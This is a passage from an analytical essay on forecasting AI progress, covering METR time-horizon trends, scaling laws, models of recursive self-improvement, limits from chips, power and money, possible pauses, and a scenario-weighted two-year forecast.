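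A forecaster who extends the line assumes that rate holds for tasks longer than any in the data, which went up to about 30 hours. If a month-long project is hardly more difficult for an AI than a week-long one, the horizon could jump from a week to a month with little improvement in ability. If longer projects require skills that short tasks don't test, the horizon could stall while ability keeps rising. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the nearly straight relationship to continue, and a fit that assumes a straight line would not reveal a change.

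### Horizons on real work

Short, well-specified tasks also differ from ordinary work. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's test greatly exaggerate what AI can do inside AI companies. Using the companies' own data, he finds that AI reaches 80% success on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the AI's favour, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some gap was predictable, because METR measures how long a task takes someone new to it, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster, but this explains only part of the gap.

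Naam adds that the gap is widening, but this depends on the success rate one chooses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates on its researchers' own tasks:

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve like METR's, fitted to the two points for each month, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The doubling time is therefore about five months, close to the trend on METR's test. The 80% horizon barely grew, from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are little evidence for a curve, especially for tasks as short as 16 minutes, but the results suggest that AI became much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. Someone who needs work that is right four times out of five would have seen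 little of the progress that the 50% horizon shows.

These figures are also harder to interpret than test results because the tasks can change. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), OpenAI warned that its staff may have given agents different work as the models improved. If staff gave them harder tasks each month, the success rates understate the progress.

### A change of slope in 2024

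The faster growth since 2024 on METR's tasks also appears in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. The research organization Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, much as Nguyen and Fithian did for tasks. The index's units have no everyday meaning, but Epoch found that the best score has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8.

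The two measures agree quite well. Naam cites a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points on the index corresponds to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every seven and a half months at 8 points a year, and every four months at 15 points a year. METR's own estimates of the doubling time also fell from about seven months to about four or less. The two sets of figures are not fully independent, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested, and companies may train for both kinds of test.

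The obvious candidate for the cause of the change is training models to reason. OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. That is five months after Epoch's date for the change, but a breakpoint estimated from a few leading models can easily be off by that much.

Better evidence comes from models that have to answer without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured their time horizons on 43 sets of questions. The 50% horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019, and is still only about three minutes for recent models such as GPT-5.5. This growth is much slower than on METR's tasks, but those tasks also allow a model to use tools, run code and correct its mistakes, so the difference includes the benefit of these abilities as well as of written reasoning.

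OpenAI's own records support this. An AI company first trains a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, then trains it further to reason and carry out tasks. OpenAI recently published its models' scores for the first stage. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that these scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over most of that period, METR's estimates for OpenAI's models rose about sixtyfold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 for GPT-5, so most of the improvement must have come from the later stages of training.

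But those later stages include more than reasoning. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 of METR's tasks covered the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, and that most of these were cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning problems. OpenAI had said publicly that it was training its Codex models for such work. We can say with some confidence that the change came after the first stage of training, but not how much of it came from reasoning itself, because no company has published an experiment that trains the same model with and without each component.

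A forecast depends on what is causing the growth, because some causes can't last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once the new kind of training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. If its share rises from 1% to 50%, the computation used for it grows 50-fold, on top of any growth in the total budget, but afterwards the share can only double. By November 2026, no clear slowdown had appeared, and Mowshowitz reports that the first stage of training had begun to improve again from GPT-5.3 onward. If he is right, one component began to improve again as another matured, which has to happen for the product of sigmoids to keep growing.

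A single jump can also look like a faster slope at first. If growth rises from 8 points a year to 15, the index is 7 points above the old line after one year, just as it would be after a one-off jump of 7 points. After three years, the two cases differ by 14 points, or about a sevenfold difference in the horizon by Naam's rule. The same ambiguity has returned for Anthropic's models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that public models alone could fit one jump at Mythos with no change in slope, but says that unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't fully check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment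 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The change is much smaller at OpenAI, where iXBT gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index, compared with Epoch's 14 points a year since late 2024.

### Smooth losses and abrupt abilities

OpenAI's scores from the first stage of training follow an older and very regular kind of trend. This trend is in the "loss", which measures how poorly a model predicts text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss falls as a power law of the computation used in training. The exponent is about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about 11%. The relationship held over many orders of magnitude, which let companies use small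 models to predict the loss of a much larger one.

Predicting what the larger model would be able to do was harder. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of "emergent" abilities, which small models lacked and larger ones had. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. Extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted this improvement.

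A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten words long and counts only if every word is right. If each word is right with the same probability, independently of the others, a steady rise in accuracy per word looks like this:

| Accuracy per word | Chance that all ten words are right |
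|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

With 50 test questions, the first two rows would look close to zero. A researcher who measured accuracy per word would have seen progress all along. Jones and colleagues used the same idea when they forecast harmful answers from tiny probabilities instead of counting failures. The reply did not show that every ability improves smoothly. The jump also still matters to a user who needs the whole answer, because the model is useless to them at one size and useful at a slightly larger one. But forecasters can use the idea to choose a better quantity to extrapolate, provided that someone can find one before the jump.

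Ge and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Sinha and colleagues that applies similar arithmetic to long tasks. It shows that small gains in single-step accuracy can compound into exponential growth in the length of task a model completes. If a model gets each step right with probability q and can't recover from a mistake, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln 2 / −ln q steps. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, so if the error rate halves at regular intervals, the length grows exponentially, even though accuracy rises by only fractions of a percentage point. This is a simplification, because real agents notice and correct some mistakes.

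OpenAI's figures show that loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The time horizon rose sharply over the same period, so a forecaster who followed only loss would have missed most of the progress. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. OpenAI admits, though, that it had little text to measure loss on, changes in how models split text into pieces may have affected the scores, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact.

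Current models still fail at some tasks, as the small models did at arithmetic. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff judged the designs and, according to Newsroom America, found none useful. A score of zero gives no trend to extend, and the time horizon on coding tasks doesn't show how close the models are to their first useful design. As with the ten-word answers, METR would need a finer measure, such as partial credit for partly useful designs, to see whether the models are improving.

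## What could take AI progress off its trend

Recursive self-improvement is the main candidate for a second mechanism in AI progress. If AI takes over enough of AI research, each generation of systems could speed up work on the next. Like the mechanisms behind dragon-kings, this feedback amplifies its own effects, and it was barely active for most of the years that METR's trend covers, when people did nearly all the research behind each new system. AI systems already write much of the code for this research, but the models in METR's update could not design useful tests, which is also part of the work.

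In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that it need not, because new ideas may become harder to find or some other input to research may run short.

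### From research labour to a growth equation

The usual model starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

When Ord applies it to AI, A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a system can do with a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour and δ is its basic productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. β is positive because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent of A is below 1, so percentage growth slows.

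Once AI systems can do the research, the amount of labour becomes the available computing power C multiplied by A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing L with C·A gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this becomes the earlier growth equation, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ exceeds β, because the extra labour then more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.1, as in the earlier example of accelerating growth. With β = 0.7, r is 0.9 and each doubling of A takes 7% longer than the one before.

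Past growth provides an estimate of the ratio λ/β. If efficiency grew at a steady percentage rate while people did the research, the growth in labour must have just offset the growing difficulty, and λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this the conventional way to infer whether the feedback would explode. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made such a comparison and concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort. In their model, full automation would then make progress accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips.

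The data are too rough to support much confidence in that. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that efficiency grew 2.5-fold, threefold and tenfold per year. These differ partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others the whole process. They also cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. If labour tripled each year, λ/β would be 0.8, 1 or 2.1, and growth slows below 1 and accelerates above it.

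Ord adds that the equation models growth in the number of AI workers, not in their intelligence. AI systems could also do research that makes their successors more intelligent, so he treats the equation as something of a lower bound.

### Why the length of each round matters

Ord's main objection is that the equation treats feedback as continuous, but researchers have to design, train and install an improvement before it can contribute to the next one. He calls the time this takes the generation time.

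If every round takes the same time, capability grows in steps:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the continuous version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity at time 1. In the stepwise version, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five rounds, about 3.3 million. If the generation time is fixed, or has a lower limit above zero, only a finite number of steps fit into any finite period. A finite number of finite steps has a finite sum, whatever the function f, so a singularity is impossible.

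This changes how likely different kinds of growth are. With a fixed generation time, growth that is faster than any exponential never reaches a singularity, whereas in the continuous model it avoids one only in rare cases. One such case is dA/dt = A · ln A, which fails the integral test for a singularity described earlier. Ord thinks it could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as A grows, in proportion to ln A.

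The stepwise model produces a singularity only if the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and A keeps growing without limit. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI systems do the research that doubles the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. These systems then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year, and infinitely many are complete after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, only five are complete after four years. After that, speed doubles four times a year, which is exponential growth of 16-fold annually.

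How fast growth is can matter more to a forecaster than whether it reaches a singularity. Ord compares two loops to show how sharp the mathematical condition for a singularity is. In one, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. This loop has no singularity, but an A starting at 1 exceeds 10^600 after four rounds, at about time 2. In the other, round n takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. This loop has a singularity at about time 100, but at half that time A is still only about 70. Ord warns that even a tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the curve unchanged would be dangerous, because it would pack a decade of progress into each year.

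He considers it quite plausible that generation time would fall to some minimum while each round kept improving A by a similar percentage. Progress would then go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially.
2. AI does more and more of it, generation time falls, and the growth rate rises.
3. Generation time reaches its minimum, and A grows exponentially again, but much faster.
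4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

A forecaster who fitted a hyperbola to the second phase could get an excellent fit and a precise date for a singularity, but the third phase would begin before that date. How soon it begins depends on which loop is driving progress. In Ord's examples, a loop takes seconds if it improves the software around a fixed model, months if it improves the first stage of training, and decades if it replaces the most advanced chip-printing technology. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon.

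Generation time, the length of each round of improvement, is easy to confuse with doubling time. METR's doubling time can shrink because rounds get shorter or because each round achieves more, but only shorter rounds can lead to a singularity. If a measure of capability kept growing in the pattern of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would help forecasters tell the two cases apart.

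### Feedback through chips and money

Better software is only one of the ways AI can contribute to its own progress. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors at once. Progress in one sector helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research everywhere. In the simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not overturn this result in the model if automation advances fast enough.

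Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the probability that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are judgements, supported only by qualitative explanations. The two chip loops are also slower than the software loop, because they require new equipment and new factories. Progress may therefore be likely to accelerate eventually but unlikely to do so within a few years. Ord's argument also applies to the six-year figure, since any minimum generation time would end the singular growth before that date. But the simulation does support the weaker claim that small amounts of automation outside software could make a large difference.

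### Can a measured slope settle it?

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose to replace speculation with a test on recorded data. If capability I always grows at least as fast as a·I^p, with p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than:

T = I₀^(1−p) / (a(p − 1))

Here I₀ is the current level. Jafari and colleagues would estimate p from a company's logs by plotting the logarithm of the rate of improvement against the logarithm of capability and measuring the slope. They suggest that operators escalate when the safety margin shrinks and shut systems down automatically if a threshold is crossed.

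The slope measured so far does not prove that capability will always grow this fast. Ord shows that whether there is a singularity depends on the whole future relationship between capability and growth, since slow growth over one range can be followed by much faster growth later, or the reverse. He regards a slope above 1 as only some evidence of an explosion.

The slope also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1. Its growth rate is A², so the measured p is 2. If someone tracks the same system with B = ln A, B also becomes infinite at time 1, but its growth rate is e^B and the measured slope equals B. The slope stays below 1 until A reaches 2.7, about 63% of the way to the singularity. Jafari and colleagues state that rescaling the individual scores does not change their p, but this example shows that taking a logarithm can reverse the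 result. This matters in practice because the Epoch Capabilities Index behaves roughly like a logarithm of the computation behind a model.

METR's time horizon could also become infinite without any explosion. Suppose an AI system cannot recover from mistakes, and its error rate per step falls steadily from 1% to zero over ten months. Its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, doubles in the first five months, reaches ten times its starting value after nine and is infinite after ten. This growth is hyperbolic, although accuracy per step rises only from 99% to 100%. As Ord points out, an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. The system might still learn inefficiently from new experience or lack creativity, and another system might do much harder tasks with less computation.

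### Is the feedback already in the data?

The record of AI capabilities is not enough to determine what could take AI progress off its trend. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks measure what AI systems can do, but not how much they speed up the development of later systems, so direct evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Nearly all of that evidence is self-reported.

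Anthropic reports that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the figure uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but no measured area had reached AL5.

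Anthropic calculated these shares from internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks. The trend is also hard to extrapolate. An S-curve fitted to just two points, 1% in February and 26% in August, would reach 50% in October 2026 and 90% the following February, but the last tasks to automate may be much harder than the first.

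Even an accurate estimate of the share of research work Claude does would not measure how much faster research has become. If Claude finished 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). This is Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that do not speed up limit the whole. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already reached such a limit, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. By the company's count, each engineer merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If writing code had taken up half of all research time, speeding it up eightfold would make research less than twice as fast.

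### A first estimate of the loop's strength

Cunningham, who works at METR, and other economists tried to measure the feedback directly. They asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Three numbers determine the answer: how much efficiency improves when research effort grows, how many index points an efficiency gain adds, and how much each extra point increases research effort.

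For the first, they assume that efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, so the two grow in proportion. For the second, they use Epoch's data, in which a 2.7-fold increase in computation adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that an equal gain in efficiency has the same effect. To sustain acceleration, those 6.5 points would have to increase research effort 2.7-fold, or by roughly 15% per point.

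They have almost no direct evidence on the third number. For a rough estimate, they take Anthropic staff's estimate that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, and spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives about 9% per point, well below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2% to 4% per point.

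A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could still more than double the pace of software progress. At 9% per point, an increase in efficiency generates about 56% of the research effort needed to repeat it. If outside inputs keep growing, the formula implies that efficiency eventually grows about 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback (1/(1 − 0.56)).

The 15% threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests. The table shows how the threshold changes with the other efficiency estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, assuming research effort still triples each year.

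| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With tenfold growth, 9% would be enough. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold in recent years, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

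The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the fourfold gain came entirely in the last 8 of the 16 points, each would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect is probably increasing. They cite Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models. Their calculation is a good reason to doubt that progress is already self-sustaining, but it gives little assurance that it won't be in 2027.

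Naam's comparison of METR's trend with the companies' own tasks, described above, is also evidence against a strong loop at present. If AI is reliable only on short research tasks, people still have to check and repair much of its longer work. But these figures measure reliability, not the pace of research, and a system that often fails can still save time if its failures are quick to detect. METR's finding that Anthropic's index has recently accelerated is some evidence for a strong loop, although more computing power or a better training method could also have caused this.

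If AI's help with research is already speeding up AI progress, a curve fitted to recent models includes that effect. A forecaster who extends the trend since 2024 and then adds a boost for this help would count part of it twice. The extra boost is justified only to the extent that the feedback becomes stronger than the continuing trend already implies.

### Accelerations that don't last

The feedback could also cross the threshold for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and describe two ways it could happen. First, AI may speed up only part of a process. If training has two steps that each take half the computation, making one of them ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55% of its former level, a 1.8-fold gain in overall efficiency. Even if that step took no computation at all, the overall gain would only be twofold. Second, there may be little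 room for improvement. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its efficiency.

Progress could also accelerate on only some tasks. AI companies can train models most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which include programming, mathematics and much of the work of making algorithms more efficient. Progress on these tasks could speed up further progress on them, while progress on work that requires judgement continues at its old pace. The time horizons on METR's coding tasks would then rise much faster, and extrapolating them to the whole economy would greatly overestimate progress. Unlike most changes of mechanism, this one could be visible early, because the trends for the two kinds of task would diverge. The gap that METR found in November between coding and tasks requiring judgement is consistent with this, but a single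 comparison cannot show whether the gap is growing.

### Limits on chips, power and money

Progress could also fall below the trend. Much of the past growth came from increasing inputs, which depend on factories, power stations and investors. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, divides the growth of effective computing power into three factors. Better hardware contributes about 1.5-fold a year, higher spending 2.5-fold and more efficient algorithms threefold. Multiplied together, these make about 11-fold a year, which the report rounds down to tenfold.

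Suppose the time horizon now doubles every four months and its growth rate is proportional to that of effective computing power. The table shows what would happen if some of the factors stopped growing.

| What keeps growing | Effective computing power per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11-fold | 4 months |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5-fold | 6.4 months |
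| Algorithms only | 3-fold | 8.8 months |

The last two rows are probably too optimistic, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A shortage of chips could therefore slow progress in algorithms too. It would also weaken recursive self-improvement, since more AI researchers would compete for the same computers.

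Growth in AI spending has to slow eventually. If spending stood at 1% of world output and kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would equal all of world output in five years. Starting from 0.1%, it would take seven and a half years, so a tenfold error in the starting figure changes the latest possible date for a slowdown by only two and a half years. A forecaster can therefore set a firmer limit on this trend than an S-curve fitted to capabilities would give. The slowdown would come much earlier than that limit, when investors stopped expecting enough revenue.

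Local opposition can also restrict supply. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Jafari and colleagues derive upper bounds on improvement from limits on power and data transfer, and argue that such bounds can sometimes rule out runaway improvement. A bound from basic physics can prove that growth must end, but current chips are so far from physical limits that the bound doesn't help predict when.

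None of these limits has to show in the capability trend before it takes effect. A company can keep increasing its computing power at the usual rate until the month it can't get more chips or electricity, and its models will stay on the trend until then. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because no flattening is visible so far. The lack of flattening is weak evidence, since a ceiling is rarely visible in early data and a sudden shortage might cause no gradual flattening. Chip orders, construction permits and grid connections would give an earlier warning than test scores, because companies need them long before they can train the next model.

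### Data and deliberate pauses

Researchers disagree about whether data will become scarce. Cunningham and colleagues cite the view that most of the apparent progress in algorithms has been progress in data. If so, companies would have to keep producing new training tasks, because better filtering of existing text gives mainly a one-time gain. Another estimate attributes most progress to algorithms that get more out of the same data, which would make a shortage less of a problem. Genewein and colleagues think models may be able to generate much of their own training data by acting in simulations and in the real world.

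A data shortage is more likely than a chip shortage to show early signs in capabilities, because it would not affect all tasks at once. Scores should level off first in fields where data are scarce and answers cannot be checked automatically. An average over many tests could hide this for a while if scores in programming and mathematics kept rising, so a forecaster would need a separate trend for each field.

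Companies and governments can also decide to stop. OpenAI paused work on some of its models in August and September 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months, a two-week delay lowers it by about 8% compared with the old trend. METR's estimates are far too imprecise to detect such a small effect, even afterwards. A year-long pause by every leading company would leave the horizon at one-eighth of its trend value. Progress might then resume parallel to the old trend or partly catch up, depending on what had stopped, since a company that delays only its releases can keep improving its models.

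A trend fitted to past AI capabilities contains no direct information about a decision to pause development. But faster growth may make a pause more likely, because more capable models can do more damage, which gives companies and governments more reason to stop. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has called for a global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI, with a way to verify that everyone complies. A forecaster could learn more about the chance of a long pause from the progress of such proposals and the safety conditions companies have set for themselves than from another year of time-horizon measurements.

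## Building an AI forecast that allows for a change of mechanism

A forecast that extends a single curve leaves no room for a new feedback loop, a chip shortage or a pause. In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials* (May 2026), Matt Runchey drew on Sornette's work to suggest that transformative AI, meaning systems that would reshape society, might not lie further along the current curve. He argued that if a mechanism absent from current progress produces it, fitting curves to that progress cannot predict it even in principle. He preferred to monitor whether the conditions for such a mechanism are developing, and proposed LPPLS, Sornette's formula for growth that accelerates towards a critical date, as one way to do this.

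### Transformative AI as a dragon-king

The dragon-king idea applies to AI progress only as an analogy. A dragon-king stands out from a population of similar events, as Paris does from other French cities. METR's trend is the history of one quantity, so it has no such population on which to run a DK-test. An analyst could treat the gains between successive leading models as a population, but the test would then show only whether one release brought an unusually large gain, not whether there had been a change of regime, which is what Runchey describes.

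His claim that curve fitting fails in principle holds only if the record contains no trace of the new mechanism. His own proposal assumes there is a trace, because LPPLS is also a curve fitted to the record.

Runchey replaces the logarithm of a share price with the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Anyone who fits the formula then commits to a critical date, an exponent m between 0 and 1, and oscillations that speed up as the date approaches. He suggests that the oscillations could arise if AI companies alternate between racing to release models and pausing for safety reviews, training and fundraising. If the exponent or the oscillations don't fit, then even before the critical date the forecaster has to give up the claim that AI is approaching a critical point.

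Runchey doesn't fit the model himself, because METR's series is too short for seven parameters. Ge and colleagues had only 15 leading models. If the critical date is early 2029 and ω is 7, the middle of the range Runchey gives, the time remaining shrinks from about ten years at GPT-2's release in February 2019 to just over two in November 2026. The formula produces only about 1.7 oscillations between those dates, which would be hard to tell apart from ordinary unevenness in release dates.

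He also misreads the exponent, m. He takes the critical date to be when the horizon becomes infinite, but that would require a negative m, as it would with share prices. With m between 0 and 1, the horizon is still finite at that date and might be 1,000 hours. He describes m = 1.5 as consistent with rapid growth, but it means that growth slows to zero at the critical date. An m below 1 wouldn't show that a singularity is coming, either. Growth on METR's tasks sped up around 2024, and any upward bend in the record pulls the estimate of m below 1, even if the bend was a single step to a faster exponential.

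### Can an exponential forecast fail?

Runchey's main complaint about METR's exponential is that METR never said what would make it abandon the curve instead of adjusting the doubling time. An exponential with a stated rate and interval can fail, since it predicts the horizon of every new model. The seven-month doubling time failed in May 2026, when even the lower limit for Claude Mythos Preview was above the prediction. METR's original five-year forecast still had almost four years to run. But METR responded by shortening the doubling time, so Runchey is right that the exponential shape itself was never at risk of being rejected.

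An LPPLS forecast still needs somebody to define "regime change" beforehand. Otherwise its critical date can pass without a clear result, as the subjective scores in Sornette's bubble experiment showed. Runchey has usefully committed to dropping the hypothesis for this measure, and saying so in writing, if a competent analyst fits the formula within twelve months and finds m outside the range or no significant oscillations.

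Forecasters can make this kind of commitment with any curve. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that the doubling time had fallen to around 135 days, from around 185 the year before, but that the very large jumps had not come. METR's current estimate for GPT-5, released that August, is 214 minutes.

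### A procedure

A forecast that allows for a change of mechanism needs seven steps:

1. State the quantity and the date. For a time horizon, this includes the set of tasks, the success rate and whether unreleased models count.
2. Extrapolate within the present regime, and give an interval.
3. List the mechanisms that could end this regime, in both directions.
4. Estimate the chance that each will do so before the date, and reserve some probability for causes that nobody has listed.
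5. Forecast the quantity under each mechanism.
6. Name the observations that would shift the weights.
7. Fix in advance what counts as failure, and who will judge it.

The choice of tasks in the first step can matter more than the choice of curve. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources as on METR's tests. On randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, it estimates that the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's tests. Two forecasters who agree about a model's abilities could therefore report horizons that differ by a factor of 40 or more because they chose different tasks.

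### How likely is a change?

Anyone with no idea what drives a trend can still estimate how long it will last. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recommends Lindy's law for this situation, which assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so it has lasted about seven years. For it to end within another two, its total life would have to be less than nine years, and more than seven ninths of it would already be over. The chance of that is two ninths, or 22%. In general:

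P(change within y years) = y / (x + y), for a trend that has lasted x years

The remaining life follows a power law with μ = 1, shifted to start at zero. Its median is seven years, and its mean is infinite.

The answer depends on when the trend began, which is partly a matter of choice. If AI progress has followed one trend since 2017, the chance of a change within two years is 18%. If the present trend began when growth sped up in April 2024, the chance is about 44%. The law also doesn't indicate whether growth will speed up or slow down. In 1960, the law would have given von Foerster's population trend, then almost 2,000 years old, a 0.5% chance of ending within ten years, but the trend ended within a few years.

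A forecaster who knows something about the possible causes can do better by estimating the chance that the conditions for each mechanism arise, then multiplying it by the chance that they change the trend. Here is an example with invented numbers for the next two years:

| Mechanism | Chance that the conditions arise | Chance that they change the trend | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of chips, power or money | 25% | 40% | 10% |
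| Long pause by the leading companies | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Much stronger feedback from AI research | 20% | 50% | 10% |

If at most one of these happens, the chance of a change is 30%: 20% for a slowdown and 10% for an acceleration. People can dispute every number in the table, but each is about something they can investigate. Lindy's law is still useful as a check. A forecaster whose list of causes adds up to only 2% should be able to explain why this trend is so much more likely to continue than its age suggests.

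### Three branches over two years

Suppose the horizon doubles every four months on the present trend, every twelve months after a slowdown and every two months after an acceleration. The next table uses the invented weights, starts from a horizon of 16 hours and assumes that any change happens at once.

| Branch | Weight | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
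| Present trend | 70% | 64-fold | 26 working weeks | 10% |
| Slowdown | 20% | 4-fold | 1.6 working weeks | 0.2% |
| Acceleration | 10% | 4,096-fold | 33 working years | 90% |

The median is 64-fold growth, but the mean is 455-fold, and nine tenths of the mean comes from the branch with a 10% probability. Lowering that branch's probability to 5% and adding the other 5% to the present trend would cut the mean to 254-fold without changing the median. A single exponential would need a doubling time of 2.7 months to reach the mean, and no branch has that doubling time.

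The timing of the acceleration matters nearly as much as the weights. If it starts after one year instead of immediately, that branch gives 512-fold growth and the mean falls to 97. Growth within each branch is also uncertain. On the present trend, it ranges from 28-fold with a doubling time of five months to 256-fold with a doubling time of three.

With so much uncertainty, the forecaster should ask which threshold matters for the decision. All three branches put the horizon above a 40-hour week, so the weights don't matter to anyone planning for that threshold. The chance that the horizon exceeds a working month is 80%, which depends on the probability of a slowdown. The chance that it exceeds a working year is 10%, the weight of the acceleration branch. A forecast based on the four-month trend alone would give no chance of exceeding a working year.

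### Observations that shift the weights

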